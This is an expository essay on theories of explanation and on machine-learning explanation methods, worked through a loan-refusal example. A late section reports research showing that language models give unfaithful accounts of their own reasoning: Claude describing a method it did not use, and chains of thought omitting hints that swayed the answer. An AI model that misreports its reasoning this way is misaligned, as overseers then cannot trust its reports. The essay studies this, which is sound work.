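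Interpreting the last sentence requires asking whether the complaint would still hold if somebody else had written the same content down clearly. If the officer mumbled, it would not, so the complaint was about the activity. If she got the lending rule wrong, the complaint would still hold, because the written version would contain the same error.

The product is also distinct from the document that conveys it. If the lender sends Ana the same reasons in English and in Spanish, she has two letters but only one explanation. If two officers tell her the same thing on different days, they have explained twice, but there is still only one explanation.

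### Which sense to define first

Philosophers disagree about how the two senses depend on each other. Ruben lists four possible views:

- We need the idea of the product to analyse the act, but not the reverse.
- We need the idea of the act to analyse the product, but not the reverse.
- Each idea depends on the other.
- Neither idea depends on the other.

Ruben says that Plato, Aristotle, Mill and Hempel were interested only in the product. For Hempel, the product was an argument that includes a law, and he deliberately left out the people who give and receive it. Batens and Meheus, in *On the Logic and Pragmatics of the Process of Explanation*, quote his aim of constructing a "nonpragmatic concept of scientific explanation", one that does not vary with who asks. Hempel compared it with the concept of a mathematical proof.

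The comparison with proofs is probably the best argument for starting with the product. A proof's validity does not depend on whether it baffles or bores a pupil. Sintonen (1993), who had earlier defended a view closer to Achinstein's, raises a related worry in *In Search of Explanations*. He says that if a scientific explanation is simply an answer that one scientist gives another, explanations become too easy to get, because nothing ties them to the world.

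However, Hempel could not leave the activity out entirely. He and Oppenheim held that the same argument can serve as an explanation or a prediction. In the morning, someone who knows the height of a flagpole and where the sun will be at five o'clock can predict the length of its shadow at that time. Once they have measured the shadow, the same calculation explains its length. *Reasons Why Arguments And Explanations Are Different* (2014) stresses that Hempel regarded the difference as pragmatic, meaning that it depends on what people already know when they use the argument.

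The same paper quotes Robert Nozick on a similar difference between proving and explaining. Someone proving a claim has to start from premises the audience already believes, while someone explaining a fact can introduce a hypothesis that nobody believes yet. If the explanation succeeds, it may give people a reason to believe the hypothesis. Nozick allowed that the proof and the explanation might have the same abstract structure. The activities clearly differ, and the dispute is about whether their products must differ too.

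Peter Achinstein thinks they must, and *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) starts from the act of explaining. According to his definition, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, a person who explains something speaks with the intention of making it understandable by getting the listener to know that what was said correctly answers the question. An officer who recites the lending rule to test a microphone is therefore not explaining anything, even if Ana overhears and works out why the lender refused her.

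Achinstein's main argument is that people can use the same words for different acts. Someone who says that Nero fiddled because he was happy seeing Rome burn may be explaining what Nero did or criticising him for it. Achinstein thinks that what a person produces by criticising cannot be the same thing as what a person produces by explaining. Since the information is the same in both cases, an explanation has to be more than information. He defines it as an ordered pair:

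(Nero fiddled because he was happy seeing Rome burn; explaining why Nero fiddled)

The second item in the pair is a type of act, explaining, rather than one person's act on one occasion. Two historians who say the same thing to explain Nero's behaviour therefore give the same explanation. Someone who says it as a criticism produces a different pair, because the second item is then criticising.

Ruben objects that the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. It works only if a person's words must come from an act of explaining to be an explanation, and he sees no good reason to accept this. A critic who tells us that Nero fiddled out of happiness has told us why Nero fiddled, whatever the critic intended. The remark can be an explanation even though we may be reluctant to call it one when it is made as a criticism. Similarly, the Evening Star is still the Morning Star, even though we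 call it the Evening Star only when it appears in the evening. Ruben concludes that there could be explanations even if nobody had ever explained anything.

This seems right, and the way people talk supports it. Investigators look for the explanation of a crash before anyone can give it. Achinstein might reply that a type of act can exist even if nobody has performed it, so the pair already exists too. But then the act adds very little, because the first item is all the investigators have to discover.

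In another of Achinstein's examples, the power goes out at home and someone asks why. An account of the missing current based on Maxwell's equations would not help, because the person wants to get the lights back on. Achinstein says that a request for an explanation comes with instructions of this kind. He also denies that "186,000 miles per second" explains what the speed of light is, because the number is too large to mean much by itself. The encyclopedia suggests that it would help to say that light can travel around the earth seven and a half times in a second.

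Neither the power cut nor the speed of light example requires us to define an explanation by the act of giving it. The power cut shows that we must know the question to judge how good an answer is. Van Fraassen's theory already allows for this by making the kind of reason wanted part of the question, and we can state a question without mentioning anyone's act of asking or answering it. People who find the number for the speed of light meaningless need a comparison, but the number is a correct answer even without one.

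The encyclopedia also criticizes Achinstein for counting answers to who-, what-, when- and where-questions as explanations, which makes it hard to say what an explaining act must be like to produce understanding. His definition refers to producing knowledge, but speaking to someone may produce only a belief, and his theory does not specify which acts are more likely to produce knowledge. The encyclopedia suggests that Achinstein may be best understood as describing the process of explanation, in which case he and Hempel were working on different questions. On this reading, we can accept much of his account of the act and still agree with Ruben about the product.

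The disagreement matters when no person does the explaining. If a program fills in Ana's refusal letter, nobody may have intended to make her understand anything. On Ruben's view, the letter still contains an explanation if the reason it gives for the refusal is correct.

### How people find an explanation

A theory of what an explanation is does not by itself tell us how people find explanations. Ilpo Halonen and Jaakko Hintikka address this question in *Toward a Theory of the Process of Explanation* (2005). Their approach grew out of Hintikka's interrogative model, which treats inquiry as a game in which an inquirer puts questions to nature. Sintonen, who had applied the model to explanation in 1993, notes that the answers may also come from a colleague or a database.

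The inquirer knows that something is so, which we can call E, but does not know why. She starts with her background knowledge, including a theory T, and makes two kinds of move. In a deductive move, she draws a conclusion from what she already has. In an interrogative move, she asks a question and adds the answer to her premises. She may ask a question only if she has already established what it presupposes. An observation she never planned can also count as an answer. She has finished when the theory and the answers A₁ to Aₙ together entail E:

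T, A₁, …, Aₙ ⊢ E

The sign ⊢ means that what is on its right follows from what is on its left. For example, a bank officer who wants to know why the lender refused Ana can start with the lending rule and ask whether Ana's income is high, then whether her savings are high. Neither is, so Ana can meet at most one condition. The refusal follows, and the officer doesn't need to ask about debt. If she had started with debt, she would have needed all three answers.

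Sintonen thinks this strategic side of inquiry matters because researchers want to learn as much as possible from a limited number of experiments. He distinguishes the big question that sets the goal of a research project from the small factual questions that help answer it. Hempel's model describes the argument after all the premises are in place. In the interrogative model, the inquirer may start with an underdeveloped theory and collect information along the way, which is closer to how scientists work.

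The interrogative model also changes what we should want from a theory. The theory need only settle each question in its subject once we add a finite number of simple facts. The lending rule does this for every applicant, with at most three facts each. If we thought only about deduction, the ideal theory would settle every question by itself, and the lending rule would do badly because we can't deduce from it alone whether the lender refused Ana.

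Batens and Meheus add a method for working out which questions to ask. They start with the fact to be explained and work backwards through the theory, keeping a record of what would have to be true for the fact to follow. Applied to Ana's refusal, the method gives three sets of conditions, each of which would be enough:

- Her income is not high and her savings are not high.
- Her income is not high and her debt is not low.
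- Her savings are not high and her debt is not low.

These are only possible explanations, and someone still has to find out which is true. Batens and Meheus say that accounts of explanation often neglect this step. They turn each candidate into questions of fact, which the inquirer can answer using everything she knows, including things outside the theory. Ana's file shows that her debt is low, which leaves only the first candidate.

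Explaining can also produce laws. In *Interpolation as Explanation*, Hintikka and Halonen (1999) use a theorem of logic proved by William Craig. If a statement F entails a statement G, then in general there is a third statement I such that F entails I, I entails G, and every non-logical term in I occurs in both F and G. They call this third statement a kind of explanation of why G follows from F, because it summarises how the two are connected.

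Suppose F is everything in Ana's file, including her employer and her town, and G says that if the lending rule holds, the lender refuses her. The employer and the town do not occur in G, so the statement I cannot contain them. One choice of I that meets the requirements is that Ana has neither a high income nor high savings. The reasoning uses nothing else about Ana, so it applies to anyone in her position and gives us the law that the lender refuses everyone who has neither. Hempel put a law among the premises from the start, but here we learn from the derivation which law is needed. Hintikka and Halonen point out that one can often apply the theorem in two ways, which give two explanations and two covering laws.

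Hitchcock (2005), in *And Away from a Theory of Explanation Itself*, finds good ideas in Halonen and Hintikka's account but thinks it does little to show what explanation is. He objects that it keeps the limitations of Hempel's deductive approach. An inquirer could still follow all the rules and derive a flagpole's height from its shadow, which would not explain the height.

Sintonen accepts that the interrogative model inherits this difficulty, but claims that it avoids some of the others, such as irrelevant premises, because it treats the search as a way of gaining knowledge. This is less clear, since an inquirer who asks whether John Jones takes birth control pills, and deduces that he will not get pregnant, also seems to follow the rules. The model is a useful account of how people gather the premises of an explanation, but we still need a theory of the product to determine which of the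 resulting derivations explain anything.

### Explaining in the mind and in conversation

People sometimes explain things without deliberately asking a question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an approach in cognitive science that treats explaining as a mental activity and an explanation as a mental representation that results from that activity or helps with it. A father who hears a high-pitched wail from the next room and runs to help his daughter has, in this sense, explained the sound as her cry, even though he has told no one and may not have reasoned consciously.

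In one version of this approach, explaining starts when an expectation fails. Suppose someone takes a small animal that hops and chirps to be a squirrel. They expect it to run away, but it flies. They then apply a more specific rule, that such an animal is a bird if it flies, and this answers the question of why the supposed squirrel flew. According to the encyclopedia, this is a rudimentary explanation, and a realistic system would also have to learn new rules.

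The psychologist Tania Lombrozo studies explanation in both senses. Her work on explanations as products includes evidence that people prefer explanations with fewer causes. She also studies how producing an explanation affects the person who makes it. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010), she and Joseph Jay Williams showed people eight pictures of robots that belonged to two invented types. A rule based on body shape fitted six of the eight, and a less obvious rule based on foot shape fitted all eight.

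Williams and Lombrozo asked some participants to explain why each robot might belong to its type and others to describe the robots. Those who explained were more likely to discover the rule about feet, while those who described learned the details of individual robots better. In two further experiments, explaining also led to more discoveries than thinking aloud or studying the robots freely. Participants came up with the explanations themselves, so the benefit did not come from being given a good one.

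In later experiments with Bob Rehder, Williams and Lombrozo found that explaining could make learning worse when the patterns had exceptions, because it led people to look for broad patterns and overgeneralise. This fits the earlier result, since explaining makes people look for a rule that covers every case, which will help them if there is one but may mislead them otherwise.

Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* draws on Lombrozo's distinction but divides the process in two, which gives three senses of "explanation":

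- The cognitive process is the work of finding an explanation. A person identifies causes of an event, perhaps by comparing it with something that did not happen, and selects some of them.
- The product is the explanation that results from this work.
- The social process is the transfer of knowledge from the person who explains to the person who wants to know, usually through some interaction between them.

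In Ana's case, the cognitive process is the officer's work of comparing the file with the rule and deciding which facts to mention. The product is the explanation that Ana has neither a high income nor high savings and so fails to meet two conditions. The social process is the conversation, in which Ana can say that she doesn't understand or ask whether a small pay rise would have been enough.

Separating the two processes helps to locate a failure. The officer may misread the file and pass her mistake on to Ana, however patient and friendly she is. Or she may read it correctly but use so many technical terms that Ana learns nothing. Miller's division also covers cases where only one process occurs, as when a scientist works out an explanation but never tells anyone. But like the interrogative model, it doesn't specify what makes a product correct.

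### Why understanding does not show that an explanation is true

An explanation that satisfies someone may still be false. Suppose the officer misreads the file and tells Ana that the lender refused her because her debt was too high. Ana follows this easily, feels that she understands, and uses her small savings to pay off part of her debt. The conversation went well, but her debt was already low, so paying it off does not help her meet a second condition, and the lender will refuse her again.

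The officer could also explain the correct reasons so badly that Ana leaves more confused than before, but her confusion would not show that the reasons were wrong.

Wright (2012) accepts that understanding is related to good explanation, but distinguishes it from the sense of understanding, which is a psychological state and, as J. D. Trout argued, not a standard for good explanations. If "understanding" means knowing the correct answer, then Ana's understanding does imply that the answer is correct. But her feeling that the answer makes sense doesn't establish that she understands in this way. To know that, we would first have to check the answer against the lending rule and her file.

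Scientists sometimes infer from an explanation's success that it is true. *Reasons Why Arguments And Explanations Are Different* sets out the usual form of this argument: something is the case, a certain hypothesis best explains it, so the hypothesis is probably true. The second premise compares one product of explaining, the hypothesis, with rival explanations, and the relief people feel when they hear it is not part of the argument. This form of inference is controversial. Van Fraassen objects that we can compare only the explanations somebody has thought of so far, and the best of those may be false.

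## Explanation methods in machine learning and what they output

Researchers have written programs that do part of the bank officer's work. An explanation method is an algorithm or procedure that takes a model, and often an input such as Ana's application, and returns an explanation output. This output can be a set of scores, a rule, a changed input, a text or a diagram. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) treats explanation in AI as both a process and a product.

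With software, we also distinguish a method from a run of it. A method is a procedure that people can use repeatedly, and a run is one use of it. We can ask how long a run took, whether the method has any mathematical guarantee, and whether the output is true of the model. A good answer to one of these questions does not imply a good answer to another.

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, argue that a model's output is only evidence, and that an explanation results when a person gives that evidence a meaning. This is a fair warning about bare numbers, since Ana learns nothing from a score of −0.5 for income unless she knows what the program compared her with.

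### Shapley feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in a prediction. One common way to calculate the numbers goes back to a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who wanted to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and calls the results SHAP values.

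The method takes the model and the case to be explained, and it only has to run the model, not look inside it. The user chooses which result to explain (the decision, say, or an underlying score) and a baseline, the reference input or inputs for comparison. The user must also decide what it means for a feature to be absent, since most models cannot run with a blank. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe several options. The simplest fills each gap with the value from a single baseline:

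v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)

Here f is the model, x is Ana's application and x′ is the baseline. S is the set of features that have Ana's values, while the rest keep their baseline values.

The baseline is an applicant who meets all three conditions, and the output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Ana differs from this applicant in income and savings but not in debt. If we first change the baseline's income to Ana's, the applicant still meets two conditions and the lender approves, so income gets 0. If we then change savings, the applicant meets only one condition and the output falls from 1 to 0, so savings gets −1. If we change savings before income, savings gets 0 and income gets −1.

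| Order of change | Income | Savings | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before savings | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Savings before income | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

The Shapley value is this average. For any number of features d, the value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the effect of changing feature i after the features in S. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i. For Ana's income, the sum has four terms:

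| Features already changed (S) | Proportion of orders | Effect of changing income | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings | 1/6 | −1 | −1/6 |
| Debt | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings and debt | 1/3 | −1 | −1/3 |

The total is again −1/2. The output answers the question of how to divide the difference between Ana's result and the baseline applicant's among the features when no order of changing them has priority. A different baseline would change the question and often the numbers.

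Lundberg and Lee show that, once we define what it means for a feature to be absent, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. First, the baseline prediction and the scores add up to the prediction for the case (here, 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0). Second, missing features get a score of zero. Third, if we change a model so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whichever other features are present, its score does not fall.

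People can still misread the scores despite these guarantees. Suppose another lender gives half a point for a high income and half a point for high savings, ignores debt, and offers a loan in proportion to the total. The baseline applicant gets 1 and Ana gets 0, so the Shapley values are again −1/2, −1/2 and 0. But a high income alone would get Ana only half a loan from this lender, while the original lender would approve her in full. The zero for debt can also mislead, because it arises only from Ana and the baseline applicant both having low debt. Her debt still matters a good deal under the original rule, since a high income alone would not get her approved if her debt were high.

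Calculating the values exactly takes too long when there are many features. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so programs usually average over a sample of the orders. A program that samples only one order for Ana will return either 0 for income and −1 for savings, or −1 for income and 0 for savings. Two runs on the same model and applicant can therefore disagree completely, and a bank officer who relied on the first of these outputs would tell Ana that her income had nothing to do with the refusal. The method is sound because the average over many runs approaches the exact values, but each of these single-order outputs is poor. With 100 sampled orders, the score for income would typically be within about 0.05 of −1/2.

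### Local surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate around a single prediction. It works like this:

1. The user describes the case in components that people can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of an image, even if the model itself uses something less readable.
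2. The program creates many altered versions of the case by removing random components.
3. It runs the original model on each version and records the prediction.
4. It gives each version a weight that shrinks with distance from the original case.
5. It selects a few components and fits a linear formula to the weighted predictions.

The weight of a version z is exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²), where D(x, z) is its distance from the original case x and σ controls how quickly the weight shrinks as that distance grows. The user chooses D, σ, the number of versions, and the maximum number of components in the formula. The output is a short list of components with positive or negative weights. It answers the question of which simple formula best imitates the model near this case.

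With Ana we can list all eight possible applicants instead of sampling. Suppose we fit a linear formula to their results, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The formula then assigns these effects to changes in Ana's application:

| How much each applicant counts | Income becomes high | Savings become high | Debt becomes high |
|---|---|---|---|
| All count equally | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Each difference from Ana divides the weight by nine | +0.82 | +0.82 | −0.18 |

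Debt matters as much as income in one formula and much less in the other, although the lender's rule is the same. The second formula is more accurate near Ana. It predicts 0.03 for her, while the first predicts 0.25 and the true result is 0. But it does worse further away. It predicts 0.67 for an applicant whose only good point is a high income, whom the lender would refuse. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, warn that a local approximation can mislead people who do not know where it stops being accurate.

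Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program correctly sorted about 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing. But for one message, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The program had learned a quirk of its data that would not help it sort messages from other sources, and this could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

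"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes two cases in which the method can fail. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no list of image patches can explain that, because the colour belongs to the whole picture. If the model is far from linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no accurate linear surrogate. The user can check for this second problem by measuring how well the surrogate matches the model on the altered versions of the case.

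### Searching for a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person who was denied a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. They wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without having to describe the inside of the model.

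The search takes the model f, the original case x and the desired prediction y′. It looks for a changed case x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large if the prediction is far from the target, and the second is large if the changed case is far from the original. The program finds the best x′ for some value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the prediction is close enough. Different starting points can lead to different solutions, so Wachter and colleagues run the program several times and suggest that a person might receive more than one solution.

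The user chooses the distance function d and may rule out some changes. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of the change in each feature by a measure of how much that feature usually varies, then adding up the results. This tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to understand.

They show how much the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student, with an average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the network predicted a slightly above-average result. They searched for changes that would lower the prediction to the average. With the plain squared distance, the search cut the grade average to 1.5 and left the exam score almost unchanged at 38.4. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the search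 lowered the exam score to 34 and kept the grade average at 3.0. For other students, the plain distance produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, which are impossible.

For Ana, the search will find either that a high income would have been enough for approval or that high savings would have been. Each is a single change, so if both count as equally large, the search's starting point may determine which one it returns. Either output correctly answers what small change would have led to approval. Neither output includes her debt, although each change works only because her debt is low. Wachter and colleagues similarly point out, in discussing discrimination, that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. In their law school example, the search did change black students' race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race.

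A counterfactual can also be accurate but useless. Image classifiers often change their answer after an alteration too small for a person to see, and knowing about that alteration does not help anyone understand the original answer. Similarly, a counterfactual about Ana's income is of no use to her if she cannot raise it before she applies again.

### Testing an output and testing a method

We can test an output for faithfulness (how accurately it describes what the model did) or plausibility (how convincing the recipient finds it). Rizzo and colleagues take both ideas from Jacovi and Goldberg, who defined a plausible explanation as one that convinces people whether or not it is faithful. The officer's mistaken claim that Ana's debt was too high was plausible but unfaithful. LIME's output for the atheism message was faithful but implausible. "Posting" is a ridiculous reason to call a message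 atheist, and the output was useful because it accurately showed that the model relied on that word.

People often judge explanation methods by how plausible their explanations look, without saying so. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, passes a prediction back through a network to find the pixels responsible. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) note in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that most experiments in the paper that introduced the method were meant to show the visual quality of the results. But an explanation that highlights the cat in a photo can look right to us even if the network relied on the sofa.

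One way to test faithfulness is to change the features whose scores are furthest from zero and see whether this affects the prediction more than changing other features does. Suppose a sampled Shapley run gives Ana 0 for income and −1 for savings. If we restore savings to the baseline value, the lender approves her, as the scores suggest. But restoring income alone also gets her approved, so this output does badly on the test. With images, researchers usually cover or blur parts of the picture. This is less conclusive, because the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data.

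To test a method, we have to compare several outputs, because a bad method can produce a faithful output and a sound method can produce a poor one. Stability tests check whether the output stays similar when we repeat the run or alter the input slightly. Shapley sampling with a single order fails these tests. Sensitivity tests check whether the output changes when the model does. A program that ignores the lender's rule and lists the conditions an applicant does not meet would fail a sensitivity test. For Ana it lists income and savings, which happens to be the correct reason for her refusal, but it would still list both if the lender switched to a rule that looked only at savings.

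### Sanity checks for saliency maps

The best-known test of sensitivity to the model comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map shows a feature attribution for an image as a picture in which the important pixels stand out. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some saliency maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image without using any trained model.

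"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two kinds of test. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a new network to memorise shuffled labels for the training images, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method explains what a network has learned, the two sets of maps should differ in each test.

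Randomizing the network's layers changed the maps made by GradCAM and those made from plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would alter the prediction. Maps from Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed even after every layer was random. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Guided BackProp could not help with tasks such as debugging a model. For some other methods, the signs of the scores changed but the object's outline was still visible, so a person judging by eye might not have noticed that the network was random.

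Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images could explain the failures. If a picture contains one centred object on an empty background, a correct map will highlight the object for a trained network and may also highlight it for a random one. They built pictures with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided BackProp highlighted just the espresso for this network, and both objects for networks that had not learned the task. Guided BackProp and plain gradients now both passed, so the test no longer gave a reason to prefer one over the other.

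Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems with the measurement. A method that returns random noise gets an excellent score, because its maps before and after randomization have nothing in common. Randomizing the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers don't respond to the grass in a picture, the grass can't affect the network's output before or after randomization, so a faithful map should leave it dark both times. When they tested faithfulness by blurring parts of the image, Guided BackProp did better than plain gradients.

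Neither reply disputes that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. They show that failing the test counts against a method only if the correct explanation should have changed, and that passing is weak evidence for the method. Researchers now tend to use the test in this more limited way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) includes it as a complementary check and cites the objections. *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains a weather model's forecasts, treats passing as necessary but not as proof of scientific validity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that sensitivity to a model's parameters does not imply faithfulness.

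Researchers have also compared trained and random models in mechanistic interpretability. Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that break a language model's internal activity into parts that people or programs can label. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on ordinary language models and on models with random parameters. In many settings, the parts received similar automatic interpretability scores for both kinds of model. A random model has learned nothing about language, so a high score alone doesn't show that the labels describe something the model learned.

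### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can also produce its own explanation when asked. The user words the question, and the model generates the answer as it does any other text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. No separate algorithm inspects the model's parameters to write the answer. Such explanations are often very plausible because models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it explanatory.

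Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, found a clear case of an unfaithful explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the sum while another computed that its last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

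Explaining the world is different from explaining the model. Carrying the 1 explains why 36 and 59 make 95, but it is not how Claude calculated the sum. The difference is easy to miss here because the arithmetic is correct.

Many models now write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether these steps faithfully reflect how a model reaches its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in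 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may differ for current ones.

Other measurements vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. It also describes a comparison, using only one kind of hint, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. A percentage for how honest a model's reasoning is would therefore mean little unless the task and the hint were also specified.

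Some researchers object to calling a chain of thought unfaithful whenever it omits a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* states in its subtitle that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection is reasonable, but suppose a model chooses B only because of a hint, and someone asks why it chose B rather than the answer it gives without the hint. They need to know about the hint. A chain of thought that discusses only the merits of B does not answer their question, even if every statement in it is true.

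### Whether a chain of thought is a process or a product

The account of carrying the 1 came after the answer, so it was only a product and played no part in reaching the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model takes each token it has written as input for the next, so the text can affect the result. This is much as working on paper helps a person multiply large numbers and also leaves a record that somebody else can check.

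Researchers can test whether a chain of thought affected a particular answer by altering the text. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them, then observed whether Claude models changed their answers. On some tasks the answer depended heavily on the text, and on others the model mostly ignored it. When changing the text makes no difference, the chain of thought looks like an explanation written alongside the decision rather than part of making it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) calls such reasoning epiphenomenal and looks for it in large reasoning models.

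Even text that affects the answer may not explain it. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small language models that could solve certain problems after writing a row of dots but not when they had to answer at once. The dots helped by giving the models room for more computation, but reading them doesn't show how the models reached their answers. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that, in general, a model's reasoning happens in its internal states and not in the text. This seems too sweeping if it means that the text never matters, since altering the text sometimes changes the answer. The paper is right that reading the text cannot tell us what else contributed to the answer.

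Suppose the lender uses a language model to decide on applications. For Ana, it writes "She meets one of the three conditions" and then refuses her. We can change "one" to "two" and let the model continue. If it now approves her, the sentence was part of the decision process as well as a product that Ana could read. But her address may also have influenced the decision without appearing in the text. To find out, we would have to change the address and run the model again, or examine its internal computation.

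## Why one question can have several explanations

Ana would have been approved with either a high income or high savings, so her refusal has two equally small counterfactual explanations. The lending rule gives no reason to prefer either.

Mattioli and colleagues write that explanations of AI decisions are "almost never unique". There can be several reasons for this. Sometimes all the explanations are true, and we only have to choose among them or combine them. In other cases at most one is true, and the one that seems most useful may be false.

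| Why there are several answers | Example | Can they all be true? |
|---|---|---|
| The wording leaves the comparison open | Ana may want to know why the lender did not approve her, or why it approved her neighbour and not her | Yes, because they answer different questions |
| Each answer gives only some of the causes | Her income was low, and so were her savings | Yes, and we can combine them |
| The answers describe different levels | The lender applies a rule, and its program carries out the rule step by step | Yes, if they fit together |
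| Rival answers fit the same evidence | The program counts conditions, or it looks up each applicant in a list | No |
| Several models fit the same data | A different rule would fit the lender's past loans equally well | Yes, but each is true of a different model |

### The comparison behind the question

Suppose Ana asks a lender, "Why did you refuse me a loan?" She could be asking why it refused her but approved her neighbour, who has the same income and debt but high savings. In that case, the difference in savings is a complete answer. She could also be asking why it refused her rather than approving her, and then her low income matters too.

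Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that philosophers have often confused these two kinds of comparison because people use "rather than" for both. A contrast class contains possible outcomes of a single case, only one of which can happen. For example, the lender cannot both approve and refuse Ana's application. What Gijsbers calls a "contrast of parallels" compares two cases that turned out differently but could have had the same outcome. The lender could have approved both Ana and her neighbour. To explain such a contrast, we have to apply the same generalisation, here the lending rule, once to each applicant.

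Questions about a model can be just as unclear. In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) considers someone who asks why a model classifies images the way it does. They may want to know which features of an image mattered, or how the labels in one dataset differ from those in another. The first answer helps predict what the model will do with similar images, and the second helps predict how its behaviour would change given different data.

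### How the baseline sets the comparison

A feature attribution needs a baseline, so a person who runs the method has to choose a comparison even if nobody asked for one. Ana's Shapley values were −1/2 for income, −1/2 for savings and 0 for debt when the baseline was an applicant who met all three conditions. Other baselines give different scores:

| Baseline | Income | Savings | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
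| High income, low savings, low debt (approved) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Low income, high savings, low debt (approved) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| All eight possible applicants, weighted equally | −1/3 | −1/3 | +1/6 |

In the first two rows, the baseline applicant differs from Ana in only one feature, so that feature accounts for the whole difference between approval and refusal.

For the last row, we compare Ana with each of the eight possible applicants and average the scores. Four of them have a high income, and in those comparisons her income gets −1/2, −1, −2/3 and −1/2. The total is −8/3, which divided by eight gives −1/3. Savings gets the same score by symmetry. Debt gets a positive score because four applicants have high debt, and Ana's low debt is an advantage over most of those four. The lender approves four of the eight applicants, so the average result is 1/2, while Ana's is 0. The three scores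 add up to the difference, −1/2.

Every row has the same rule, method and applicant, Ana. Only the baseline changes, and it determines whether the output attributes the result to Ana's income, her savings or both. The baseline serves as the contrast class in a why-question. Just as Adam's hunger answers only some of the questions about the apple, "because your income is low" explains how Ana differs from the baseline applicant in the first row, but not from the one in the second.

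Mattioli and colleagues make the same point about Integrated Gradients, a method that explains a neural network's prediction by tracking how the prediction changes as the input changes from a reference to the actual one. The method can explain an input only in relation to that reference.

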